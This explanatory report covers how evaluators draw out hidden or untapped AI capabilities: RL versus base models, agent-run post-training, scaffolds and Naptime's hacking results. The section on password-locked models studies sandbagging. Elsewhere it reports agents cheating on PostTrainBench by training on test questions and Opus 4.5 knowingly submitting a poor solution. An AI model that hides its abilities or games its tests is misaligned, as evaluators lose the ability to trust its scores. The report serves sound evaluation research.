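In a hypothetical case, a base model solves each of 100 problems 2% of the time, while a trained model solves 80 of them 95% of the time and never solves the other 20. The trained model scores 76% to the base model's 2% with one attempt per problem, but the base model leads 99% to 80% with 256 attempts.

Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossover in every model family they tested. They compared Qwen2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning tasks. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In another run, training raised the single-attempt score from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the score at 256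 attempts fell.

With so many attempts, a model could reach some correct answers by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 such problems it answered correctly, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Coding tests, where passing by luck is very unlikely, showed the same pattern. The team also gave the base models no worked examples in the prompt, which probably lowered their scores and so does not explain why they came out ahead.

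By contrast, a Qwen model distilled from R1's reasoning outscored its base model however many attempts each was given. Yue and colleagues concluded that a stronger teacher can give a model new ways of reasoning, whereas reinforcement learning as then practised only made existing ones more frequent. DeepSeek's account partly supports this. The company says the base model had been trained on a lot of mathematics and code, including some answers that OpenAI models had written and other people had posted online. The base model could therefore already produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select.

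Lambert interprets the training's efficiency in the same way. Reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems can be enough to beat fine-tuning on millions of worked solutions, which would be surprising if the model were learning mathematics from scratch. He accepts that post-training can also teach new skills. In one fine-tuning project, OpenMathInstruct 2, performance was still improving at up to 14 million examples. But he says it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new, since the pretraining data may have contained it.

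The training method supports both sides. If all 16 answers to a question are wrong, they get the same reward apart from format, so the model learns nothing about how to get that question right. If the model solves a question once in a thousand attempts, only 1.6% of groups of 16 answers will include a correct one. Reinforcement learning therefore has to begin with problems the base model sometimes solves. But practice on easier problems may raise the chance of solving a harder one from one in a thousand to one in twenty, and the model can then learn from that one too. This is the reasoning behind a curriculum, which orders training problems by difficulty. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training with a curriculum can take a model beyond the capabilities of its base model.

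Yue and colleagues also studied fairly small models, with at most 32 billion parameters, and short training runs compared with DeepSeek's. They left open whether a model trained for much longer would eventually overtake its base model, and suggested longer interaction with an environment as one way this might happen.

For agents, the distinction between adding ability and bringing it out may not matter much. Suppose training raises the chance of getting each step of a task right from 50% to 95%, and one mistake ruins the attempt. On a ten-step task, success rises from 0.1% to 60%, and the base model would need about 930 attempts to match the trained model's chance of success in one. On a twenty-step task, it would need about 465,000. The base model could already do each step, but in practice nobody would get it to complete the twenty-step task. Real agents can recover from some mistakes,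 so these numbers are only illustrative, but the MiMo results point the same way. The post-trained model solved more software tasks in one attempt than the base model did in eight.

The danger also depends on whether the attacker can recognise success. Someone trying to break into a server finds out at once which attempts worked, so a base model that succeeds once in 256 attempts is already useful to them. Someone asking for a laboratory procedure may be unable to pick the one correct answer out of 256. For that person, a model that is right most of the time is a new danger, even if it has learned nothing that the base model didn't already know.

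Evaluators with access to a base model could still get an early warning by sampling many answers to each problem. Yue and colleagues tested six training algorithms, and with each one the trained models' single-attempt scores stayed more than 40 points below the base model's score with 256 attempts (pass@256). A high pass@256 on a checkable test would therefore suggest that training could raise the single-attempt score a great deal. A low pass@256 would be reassuring only for short tasks, and only if longer or better-ordered training does not improve models more than Yue and colleagues observed.

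### Can outsiders do the training themselves?

Developers have more computing power and data than outsiders, and they can practise on their own earlier models. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) measured how much an AI agent could improve a model without most of these advantages. They gave the agent a small base model, one H100 graphics processor, internet access and ten hours to raise the model's score on a single benchmark. The agent chose the data and the training method. It could not train on the test questions or swap in a different model, and another model checked for cheating. The graphics processor cost at most about $30 per attempt.

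The comparison covered four base models, with between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on seven benchmarks, for 28 combinations. In March 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, averaged 23.2%. The versions the developers had post-trained and released averaged 51.1%, and the base models averaged 7.5% before any post-training.

Agents have improved quickly since then. *TrainExplorer* (2026), from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, Alibaba and other institutions, describes a group of agents that consults a library of more than 300 research papers and changes one part of the training at a time. The group reached 39.0% using GLM-5.2, compared with 31.7% for the same model in Claude Code and 36.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. The scores below are percentages averaged over the four base models.

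| Task | Base model | Base model with examples in the prompt | GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | TrainExplorer | Developers' versions | Share of gap TrainExplorer closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling (BFCL) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 94.4 | 92.0 | 85.0 | 108% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 69.5 | 78.5 | 87.0 | 87% |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 30.1 | 31.8 | 36.2 | 84% |
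| Short programs (HumanEval) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 64.0 | 59.0 | 71.5 | 79% |
| Health advice (HealthBench) | 9.5 | 19.1 | 27.4 | 30.9 | 43.3 | 63% |
| Creative writing (Arena-Hard) | 1.3 | 7.2 | 26.4 | 34.7 | 70.2 | 49% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 7.5 | 11.4 | 29.2 | 35% |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 51.1 | 72% |

The benchmark weights each task in inverse proportion to the gap between the base model and the developers' version, so the 72% in the last row is the plain average of the seven shares above it. Prompting alone closes about a quarter of the gap. On GPQA, the base models score 8.5%, below the 25% expected from random guessing. Much of the early gain therefore comes from teaching them to answer in the right format.

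Outsiders clearly beat developers on function calling, where a model must write a correct command for a software tool. In the March experiments, an agent trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89%, compared with 67% for Google's own version. Another trained SmolLM3-3B to 91%, compared with 84% for Hugging Face's version, although Hugging Face had trained specifically for tool use. An agent also beat Google on GPQA, by 33% to 31%. TrainExplorer closed the smallest share of the gap on competition mathematics, the kind of task on which reinforcement learning greatly improved R1-Zero.

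The outsiders have one advantage in this comparison: an agent produces a separate specialised model for each benchmark, whereas the developer's single version has to chat, write code, use several languages and refuse harmful requests. This may still be the right comparison for dangerous capabilities, because an attacker needs only one specialised model. The developers have larger budgets, and their post-training can take thousands of hours of processor time.

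Some agents also used other developers' work. Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which scored 36.4% in their set-up, had distilled from a larger model in 10 of its 28 runs. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did. The rules allow distillation, but the resulting gain partly reflects the larger model's post-training. Some agents cheated, for example by training on the test questions or submitting a model that the developer had already post-trained. Runs that the checker catches get the base model's score.

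Gao and colleagues also improved someone else's finished model. They collected sessions in which stronger AI agents trained small models, kept 324 good sessions and fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on them. Its PostTrainBench score rose from 13.1% to 30.0%, about level with GLM-5.2. All the models ran in the same scaffold, so the scaffold does not account for the gain. The model completed a training run in only 15 of the 28 combinations before the fine-tuning and in all 28 afterwards, so much of the gain came from carrying out the work reliably.

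This result challenges METR's tentative conclusion more than R1-Zero does, because Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had already been through its developer's post-training and the task is a simple form of AI research, one of the dangerous capabilities that evaluators test for. Training on a modest number of examples more than doubled the score from the 13% that an evaluator who ran only the released version would have reported. However, the improvement depended on having better models to learn from, and the training tasks closely resembled the test.

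Matching a developer's whole post-training is much harder than matching it on one task. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) describes how Marin, an open laboratory with non-profit funding, post-trained its own model, Snowball, to about the level of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. Feuer put Snowball nine to fifteen months behind the best open models of similar size and described the open software for reinforcement learning as immature. Post-training data is also scarcer than pretraining data. Everyone could pretrain on Wikipedia, public code and the rest of the web, but post-training needs tasks instead of documents, and no comparable public collection of tasks exists (Hall, 2026, *There is no posttraining data commons*). Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, said that complete post-training at the frontier was rapidly moving out of reach for groups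 without large resources, as pretraining had by early 2023.

An outside evaluator with the weights and a way to score answers may therefore be able to train a model for one dangerous task, even if it can't reproduce everything the developer did. However, the PostTrainBench models are tiny compared with frontier models, which would need more than a single processor to train.

### Recovering abilities that a model hides

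Evaluators also worry that a model may have an ability and not show it, either because its developer trained it to do badly on tests or because the model itself has a reason to. To study this, researchers trained language models to use an ability only when the prompt contains a password, then tried different methods of recovering it without the password. Because they know the score with the password, they can measure how much of the ability each method misses, which is impossible with an ordinary model.

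The researchers tried three main approaches: prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which alters a model's internal states while it runs. Some of the models had an ordinary password lock, and others had a tougher one made with circuit-breaking. On multiple-choice questions about weapons of mass destruction, prompting methods such as including a few correct answers as examples recovered the hidden ability from both kinds of model. Steering did not work. On programming problems, which require the model to write a whole solution, only fine-tuning got past the tougher lock. The researchers recommended fine-tuning wherever evaluators have the access for it.

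That makes access to a fine-tuning interface valuable, especially for agent tasks, which are more like writing a program than answering a multiple-choice question. Still, real cases may be harder than these experiments. The researchers knew which ability was missing and had correct examples to train on, while an evaluator who suspects that a model is hiding expertise in biology may have neither.

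Fine-tuning can also miss abilities that nobody has hidden. In another experiment, researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT-3.5 to play chess and found that its playing strength varied widely with how they wrote out the games in the prompt. A single round of fine-tuning in one format may therefore leave a large elicitation gap. Eliciting a skill the model already has also doesn't show what long reinforcement learning could build from a skill it has only in part.

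### Is untapped capability growing or shrinking?

The online debate over METR's GPT-4 result was mainly about this question. The participant who opened it argued that AI companies were building up untapped capability by moving on to new models before they understood the old ones. When OpenAI released GPT-3, nobody knew most of what people would later get it to do, and far more research goes into new models than into getting more out of old ones. If this argument is right, a model may already be well past a danger threshold when a test first shows it reaching one.

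Another participant's best guess was that the gap had shrunk or stayed the same since GPT-4. Reinforcement learning is a form of elicitation, and developers now do a great deal of it, so further elicitation should add less on tasks like those in training. On messier tasks, with goals that are hard to check, models may still fall well short of what they could do. The participant suggested a rough limit for those, which was to assume that with better elicitation a model could do as well on messy tasks as it does on the tasks it trained for.

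This suggestion is useful for setting a safety margin because it replaces an arbitrary number with one that evaluators can measure. But it requires them to match a messy task with a trained task of similar difficulty, which may be hard. One analysis of METR's task data looked for simple, measurable properties that would explain why agents do so well on some tasks. It found little support for any of them, though its author mostly blamed the limits of the data and method. A third participant objected that a rough limit would not be enough for high assurance, since elicitation methods might gradually stop working on more advanced models without anyone noticing.

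Sceptics of a large gap thought that even the best possible elicitation could not bring the best models of 6, 12 or 18 months earlier up to the level of current ones. The older models seemed to them to fail for lack of intelligence, which a scaffold can do little to fix. The participant who had called METR's gains small beside OpenAI's granted that reasoning models had revealed untapped capability in post-training, but did not know how much remained. The person who opened the discussion replied that people in three years would know how to do much more with today's models, even if nobody could yet name the technique.

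The two sides were partly discussing different gaps. Those who saw little capability left to elicit were mostly thinking of coding and of what a model can do at a reasonable cost. The participant who thought the gap was stable estimated that using vastly more computation on each task might deliver the next 6 to 12 months of progress early, but would be too expensive for most purposes. The same participant found it plausible that a decent amount of elicitation could make models much more helpful to someone building a biological weapon, and that open-weight models are therefore more dangerous than they look.

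## How much a scaffold adds to a finished model

Outsiders can build a scaffold for any model with a public interface, but developers also build their own, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. If a model performs much better in these products than in evaluators' scaffolds, the evaluators' scores understate what the model can do.

### Claude Code and Codex against METR's scaffolds

In February 2026, METR compared both products with the two scaffolds it uses for most of its time-horizon measurements. Time horizon here means the length of task that an agent completes half the time.

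METR's simpler scaffold is ReAct, in which the model takes an action, receives the result and takes another. The other scaffold, Triframe, runs several copies of the model before every action. One copy suggests a strategy, several propose actions in parallel, and others rate the proposals. Triframe then carries out only the highest-rated one.

Codex is a loop much like ReAct, with a more sophisticated tool for editing files. Claude Code is also a loop, but its main agent can start subagents to search the code or plan the next steps. Both products have much more elaborate prompts than METR's scaffolds, including instructions to keep a to-do list on long tasks. Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned these products for their own models, while METR has not tuned ReAct or Triframe for any one company's models.

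METR already had time horizons for Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. It then measured Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, adding messages that told the agent how many tokens it had left and making the software retry requests that timed out. METR also looked for tasks on which the developers' scaffolds did far worse than its own and read those transcripts. In some cases, the scoring code had rejected correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks, so METR re-scored them. This search could only raise the scores of Claude Code and Codex. But preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe, so METR was probably comparing each developer's product with the better of its own two scaffolds for that model.

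METR used bootstrap samples to judge whether the differences could be due to chance. An analyst makes each sample by drawing results at random from the original set, allowing repeats, until the new set is the same size, then recalculates both time horizons. Doing this many times shows how easily a slightly different set of results could have changed which time horizon was longer.

Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples with Opus 4.5. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5% of the samples with GPT-5, so Triframe won in about 85%. Neither difference is significant by the usual standard, which requires one scaffold to win at least 97.5% of the samples. These percentages show how consistently one scaffold won, not by how much, and either scaffold in each pair could still have a moderate advantage that the results are too noisy to detect.

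METR allowed 8 million tokens per run for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5, and the developers' scaffolds might have needed more. To check, METR plotted what each agent would have scored at smaller budgets, counting every unfinished run as a failure. The curve for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off, so METR measured that agent again with 32 million tokens. The preliminary time horizon barely changed.

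The transcripts point to a different handicap, which is that Claude Code and Codex are mostly used by people who check in on the work, while METR's agents have to finish alone. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by writing a report to a nonexistent user and offering to do further work. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor at the last step, and submitted it anyway. METR thought that small changes, such as prompts telling the agent not to give up early, might improve the developers' scaffolds moderately. It also tested GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, which might work much better in Codex, though METR doubted that the switch would more than double the time horizon.

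In earlier trials, METR had also seen no major improvement over its own scaffolds when it used Claude Code with Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, and Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

Because each pair of runs used the same weights, METR's comparison isolates the effect of the scaffold. Anthropic and OpenAI showed no advantage in scaffolding on these tasks, so any advantage they have in raising their models' scores comes from training the weights. This surprised some observers, since many programmers had credited Claude Code and Codex with much of the improvement in AI coding during 2025. The programmers and METR can both be right if the products mainly help people work with a model. METR's comparison does not include any private scaffolds the two companies may use for their own dangerous-capability tests.

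### The best scaffolds on SWE-bench

The best scaffolds reliably raised SWE-bench scores in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. AISI compared the strongest model available at each date in a simple ReAct agent with the strongest model in the best scaffold built outside AISI. The report calls the models in the simple agent "base models", meaning finished models with minimal scaffolding. The gain peaked in late 2024, at "an almost 40% increase in average success rate".

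This could be a relative increase, such as from 40% to 56%, or a rise of 40 percentage points, such as from 20% to 60%. AISI does not specify, though the wording fits a relative increase slightly better. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites a forecasting study from the same period by Pimpale and colleagues, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. That is a rise of 29 points, or 88%, which does not settle which kind of increase AISI meant.

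METR's 8-point gain on GPT-4 was a relative increase of 27%. If AISI's figure is also relative, the best scaffolds of late 2024 did somewhat better than METR had. If it is in points, they added about five times as much as METR did.

AISI also observed that even the newest and strongest models in the simple agent had historically performed worse than the previous generation's best agent. On this benchmark, a good scaffold improved performance more than a generation of developers' progress did. This weakens the argument from the online debate that METR would have gained more by waiting six months for better models than by improving its scaffold.

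The series probably overstates what a single outside evaluator could add. AISI took the best result from all the scaffolds that others had built, and many teams tune their agents to SWE-bench because it is public. An evaluator with new private tasks would not have other teams' tuned agents to choose from. "Externally developed" also seems to mean developed outside AISI, which could include scaffolds from the model developers.

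The gap had begun to narrow in AISI's most recent tests, but AISI could not tell whether scaffolds were becoming less useful. The benchmark may have been nearing its ceiling. If a model already solves 75% of the tasks with a simple agent, no scaffold can add more than 25 points. Scaffolds also take time to develop, so the newest models may not yet have received as much attention as older ones. AISI thought scaffolding might still be an important way to advance capabilities.

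METR's comparison is consistent with a real narrowing. METR's ReAct agent is a simple loop like AISI's minimal agent, and Claude Code could not beat it with Opus 4.5 a year after the peak on SWE-bench. But the tasks were different, so the two results do not form a single trend.

### Three scaffolds and five models on GAIA

In June 2026, Starace ran a controlled comparison on GAIA, the set of assistant tasks that carried a fifth of the weight in METR's GPT-4 experiment. The comparison used 53 Level 1 questions and 86 harder Level 2 questions, with three attempts at each. Starace registered the hypotheses and design in advance.

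The first scaffold was an ordinary ReAct loop. The second, Planner-Actor-Rater, had one role that broke the task into parts, one that carried them out and one that reviewed progress. In the third, planner-then-executor, the model wrote a plan without using tools, and the plan then went into a fresh prompt for execution. The table gives the gap in percentage points between each model's best and worst scaffold.

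| Model | Level 1, faulty runs excluded | Level 2, faulty runs excluded | Level 2, faulty runs counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The faulty runs came from a mismatch between Anthropic's interface and its published software, and were concentrated among Opus and Sonnet runs in the two structured scaffolds on Level 2. Counting them as wrong penalises those scaffolds for an unrelated fault. Excluding them could inflate the same scaffolds' scores, because the fault occurred when the model got an error fetching a web page, which may happen more often on harder questions. The best estimate for Opus on Level 2 is therefore between 14 and 28 points.

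The scaffolds also had different tools, which could account for some of the 28 points. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two had web search and a text editor. Planner-Actor-Rater and planner-then-executor had identical tools, so comparing them isolates the effect of the loop's structure. Gemini scored 75.2% on Level 2 with the first and 86.0% with the second, a difference of nearly 11 points.

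Each gap is the best of three scores minus the worst, so chance alone would produce a gap even if all three scaffolds were equally good. The 6-point gap for GPT-5.5 is therefore weak evidence that its scaffold mattered. Starace also turned off the models' reasoning mode to control costs. A scaffold that makes a model write a plan may partly replace the reasoning the model would otherwise do, so the gaps could be smaller in normal use.

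Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. Among the Claude models, this held on Level 1 once the faulty runs were excluded, but on Level 2 Opus had the largest gap. In the same analysis, Planner-Actor-Rater clearly beat ReAct on Level 2 for the Claude models, but not for Gemini or GPT-5.5. Evaluators therefore cannot assume that the best scaffold for one company's model will be the best for another's.

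The structured scaffolds used fewer tool calls and recovered from tool errors more often. On Level 2, ReAct agents averaged 22 tool calls per attempt and reached a correct answer in 38% of the runs in which a tool returned an error. Planner-Actor-Rater agents averaged about 9 calls and recovered in 57% of such runs. Starace suggests that the rater may catch errors and redirect the work, although the study did not test this. A simple safeguard is to run at least one alternative scaffold to check whether a score depends heavily on the first.

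The scaffold may matter less for ranking models. Starace cites a study by Ndzomga of 33 scaffolds on eight benchmarks, in which changing the scaffold made exact scores harder to predict but left the ranking of models stable. An outsider with an ordinary scaffold may therefore be able to tell which of two models is stronger without knowing whether either has passed a danger threshold.

### Strong models that write scaffolds for weaker ones

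AI models can now write scaffolds in place of people. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had strong models build scaffolds for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini, without changing its weights. The tasks came from four benchmarks of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, believe and want. Each builder received 195 labelled examples, wrote a scaffold, looked at its mistakes and revised it. The team then ran the finished scaffold on 3,900 questions.

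GPT-5.4-mini averaged 48.8% with a plain prompt and 76.3% across 57 runs with AI-built scaffolds. The best of these scaffolds, which GPT-5.5 built in Codex, raised its score to 91.2%, and a scaffold designed by people raised it to 93.9%. GPT-5.4, the larger model, scored 61.9% with the plain prompt. The scaffolds that GPT-5.4-mini built raised its own score by 17 to 22 points.

But many of the best scaffolds hardly used GPT-5.4-mini. Their builders had noticed regularities in the questions and written ordinary programs to answer them. Code answered every question in one run, which scored 87.9%, and 86% of the questions in the run that scored 91.2%. Qian and colleagues found that accuracy tended to rise with the share of questions answered by code.

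Such a score measures the whole agent, and most of the ability may come from the scaffold. Anyone using these scores to judge whether GPT-5.4-mini is dangerous would have to ask who could write an equivalent scaffold. An attacker with access to GPT-5.5 would have little use for the smaller model. But if someone published the scaffold, people without a strong model could benefit from the strong model's work.

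The experiment is also another test of developers' own scaffolds. Qian and colleagues ran the builders both in Cursor, a coding tool from another company, and in the tool made by the builder's developer. The developer's tool scored higher in five of eight comparisons, but its average lead over all eight was only 1.3 points, which could easily be chance. For Opus 4.7, Claude Code did worse than Cursor when the model reasoned briefly and 3 to 5 points better when it reasoned for longer. Using a stronger builder raised scores far more than changing the tool did.

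### Why the gain depends on correctable errors

Qian and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with a stronger target, Gemini-3.5-flash. The table gives average scores with a plain prompt and with the scaffolds that five builders wrote for each target.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.5-flash |
|---|---|---|
| BigToM | 50% → 89% | 49% → 92% |
| Hi-ToM | 57% → 73% | 82% → 77% |
| MMToM-QA | 41% → 70% | 75% → 84% |
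| MuMA-ToM | 47% → 71% | 98% → 96% |

The stronger model gained as much as the weaker one on BigToM, where both started at about 50%. The scaffolds lowered the stronger model's scores on the two benchmarks where it already did best.

A simple equation accounts for this pattern. Let p be the model's success rate before the change of scaffold, c the share of its failures that the new scaffold corrects, and b the share of its successes that the scaffold spoils. Then

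gain = c(1 − p) − bp.

For GPT-5.4-mini, the eight strongest scaffolds corrected 83% of the failures and spoiled 7% of the successes on average, which gives a gain of about 39 points from a starting score of 48.8%. At the same rates, a model that started at 98% would lose about 5 points, because it would have few failures to correct and many successes to spoil. The two effects would cancel at a starting score of 92%. The rates differ between models and tasks, and Gemini lost about 2 points on MuMA-ToM.

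Across combinations of builder, benchmark and target, Qian and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between the gain and the starting failure rate. Part of that correlation is automatic, because a gain cannot exceed the failure rate, and a starting score that is too low by chance inflates both.

A high failure rate also does not guarantee a large gain, since c depends on why the model fails. A scaffold can often help if the model puts the answer in the wrong format, loses track of the task or stops early. METR's elicitation guidelines call these failures spurious. If the model does not understand the problem, planning and reviewing may only produce a better-organized wrong answer. On GAIA, Opus scored 56% on Level 2 in ReAct, and the best scaffold removed nearly two-thirds of its failures there. Haiku also failed often, but it handled documents badly even in the structured scaffolds.

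The equation helps explain why METR found so little difference between scaffolds. METR's suite contains many tasks that the models fail, so Claude Code and Codex had plenty of room to improve on METR's results. They did not, probably because neither product's loop and prompts could correct most of the remaining failures. Developers have also trained away many of the easily corrected failures. For example, post-training almost eliminated the runs in which MiMo made no change to the code, which leaves few such runs for a scaffold to fix.

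A developer's training can therefore shrink the gain from scaffolding on the kinds of tasks the training covers, while leaving a large gain on others. Specialised scaffolds have made a great difference in cybersecurity, for example, as Naptime did for GPT-4 Turbo. A small gain on ordinary software tasks is weak evidence about a dangerous capability, so an evaluator testing for that capability needs to estimate c for it by reading failed runs and trying a second scaffold.

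### What METR now finds hard to measure

Even METR does not give every model the same elicitation. According to Starace, METR's original time horizon paper reported two to three engineer-weeks of scaffold tuning for two models and less for the rest, and treated the results as reasonable lower bounds. In January, METR (2026) moved its tests from its own software to Inspect, an open-source framework from AISI, and changed its task suite. The new time horizons for 14 models generally fell within the old confidence intervals.

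By November, the larger problem was finding suitable tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models and concluded, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in its original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. METR's original plot showed time horizons doubling every four months. At that pace, a scaffold that doubled a model's time horizon would give the same gain as about four months of progress.

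Long tasks are expensive to test because METR compares agents with people. Two human attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time. METR staff have said in online discussions that work taking more than about 16 hours is often hard to package as a self-contained test. MirrorCode, a suite built by METR and Epoch AI, was already partly saturated during development. A test cannot show which of two scaffolds is better if both solve nearly every task.

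Work that requires judgement is hard to score, however long the task is. Newsroom America describes two of METR's newer tasks. In one, models designed AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In its June progress report, METR (2026) had similarly found that agents inside AI companies completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, but were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary.

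Poor results on such tasks are hard to interpret because elicitation also depends on scoring. The builders in Qian and colleagues' experiment improved their scaffolds by checking them against labelled answers, and reinforcement learning needs a reward for each attempt. Without a quick and reliable score, neither developers nor outsiders can easily tell whether a new scaffold has helped, so the elicitation gap on these tasks could be large but undiscovered.

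METR is also trying a measure in which people work with a model. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster, with help from either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, assigned at random. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because a person can notice a bad plan or restart a stalled agent, as users of Claude Code and Codex do, the score depends on that person's skill as well as on the model and its scaffold.

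## Outside teams that scored higher than the first testers

Anthropic's and OpenAI's scaffolds did not beat METR's, but METR is experienced at building agents. If the first tester uses a much weaker set-up, a second team can get a far higher score from the same model. This has happened in tests of hacking and AI research, two dangerous capabilities that developers regularly test for.

### CyberSecEval 2 and Project Naptime

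Meta released *CYBERSECEVAL 2*, a suite of security tests, in April 2024, around the launch of its Llama 3 models (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024). For one part of the suite, the team used software to generate small random programs, plant a flaw in each and record an input that exploits the flaw. Because the programs were new, no model could have memorised the answers, and the recorded input guaranteed that a solution existed. The team wanted tests that would be hard but not impossible for the best models of the time.

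Some of the tests involved buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data into a buffer than it can hold, overwriting the memory next to it. The model had to find an input that changed a neighbouring value to a number in a required range. It got half a point for changing the value at all and a full point if the new value was in the range.

Most models scored zero on these tests, and GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.05. Bhatt and colleagues concluded from the low scores across the suite that language models were not yet likely to disrupt attack or defence in this area. This seemed reasonable because the programs were much simpler than real software, so a model that failed on them would presumably fail against a real target too.

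But the test conditions would have handicapped any human expert. Each model received a program's source code and had to reply with only the input. It could not write out its reasoning, run the program or correct an answer that was nearly right.

Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, made five general changes in a framework called Naptime. They let the model reason at length, run the program and observe the result, and use tools such as a debugger and a Python interpreter. Software checked every proposed solution, and the model could make several separate attempts of up to 16 steps each. The table gives average scores on the buffer overflow tests, all from Project Zero's own runs.

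| Model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

GPT-4 Turbo scored only 0.20 with 20 attempts at Meta's prompt, but 0.71 with a single attempt using Naptime. Most of the rise from 5% to 100% that Barnett and Thiergart cite therefore came from letting the model work on the problem, and the rest came from giving it more attempts. The percentages also understate the change, because every success in Project Zero's runs of Meta's prompt earned only half a point. GPT-4 Turbo went from never fully solving a test to solving all of them.

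GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing from Naptime. Glazunov and Brand thought that a model needs a certain level of ability to benefit from a complex set of tools, because it has to use several of them correctly in a row. With 20 attempts at Meta's prompt, the two OpenAI models had looked equally weak. Gemini 1.5 Pro had looked much weaker than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but beat it by a wide margin with Naptime. Model rankings evidently aren't stable if one of the set-ups is poor enough, although the study of 33 scaffolds that Starace cites found that they were.

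Meta's prompt also didn't tell the model that the program had a memory flaw to exploit, and Project Zero at first left this out too. Adding one sentence about the flaw raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score with 20 attempts from 0.26 to as much as 0.72, so many of its earlier failures were what METR calls spurious.

The gains on Meta's more advanced memory tests were smaller and had several causes. The best score rose from 0.24 in Meta's report to 0.76, which GPT-4 Turbo achieved with Naptime. GPT-4 Turbo had started at 0.16 in a single attempt. Its score doubled to 0.32 when Glazunov and Brand added a standard tool that detects memory errors more consistently, before they changed anything about how the model worked. They then noticed that some of the programs had an easy solution that Meta had not intended. Without it, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.55 with Naptime and 20 attempts, compared with 0.32 for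 Meta's prompt with the same error detector and number of attempts.

Google and Meta develop their own AI models, but both were outside testers of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The rise from 5% to 100% is therefore a difference between two outside testers' results on a finished model. One of them, Google's Project Zero, specialised in finding software flaws and had been working on its Naptime framework since mid-2023. Project Zero published no Naptime results for Llama 3, so the case does not show how far Meta had underestimated its own model.

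Glazunov and Brand did not conclude that GPT-4 Turbo was dangerous. They called its vulnerability research "rather basic" and pointed out that every test program contained a flaw, whereas much of a real researcher's work is finding the right place to look. Meta's conclusion about attacks in 2024 may well have been correct, though its low scores were poor evidence for it. High scores were also poor evidence of danger. Bhatt and colleagues had written that a model able to solve the tests reliably would represent a significant breakthrough in exploiting flaws. Two months later, Project Zero had a model that reliably solved one set of the tests, but saw no breakthrough.

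### Palisade's open competitions

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, had produced a similar jump. The highest reported success rate for GPT-4o on InterCode-CTF, a popular set of hacking exercises, was 40%, and Palisade reached 92% with the same model after five weeks of work. In 2025, it opened the work to anyone. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes two competitions that Palisade ran with the training company Hack The Box, in which AI agents and human teams attempted the same challenges. Both were capture-the-flag contests, where a team proves it has broken into a system by finding a hidden string of text.

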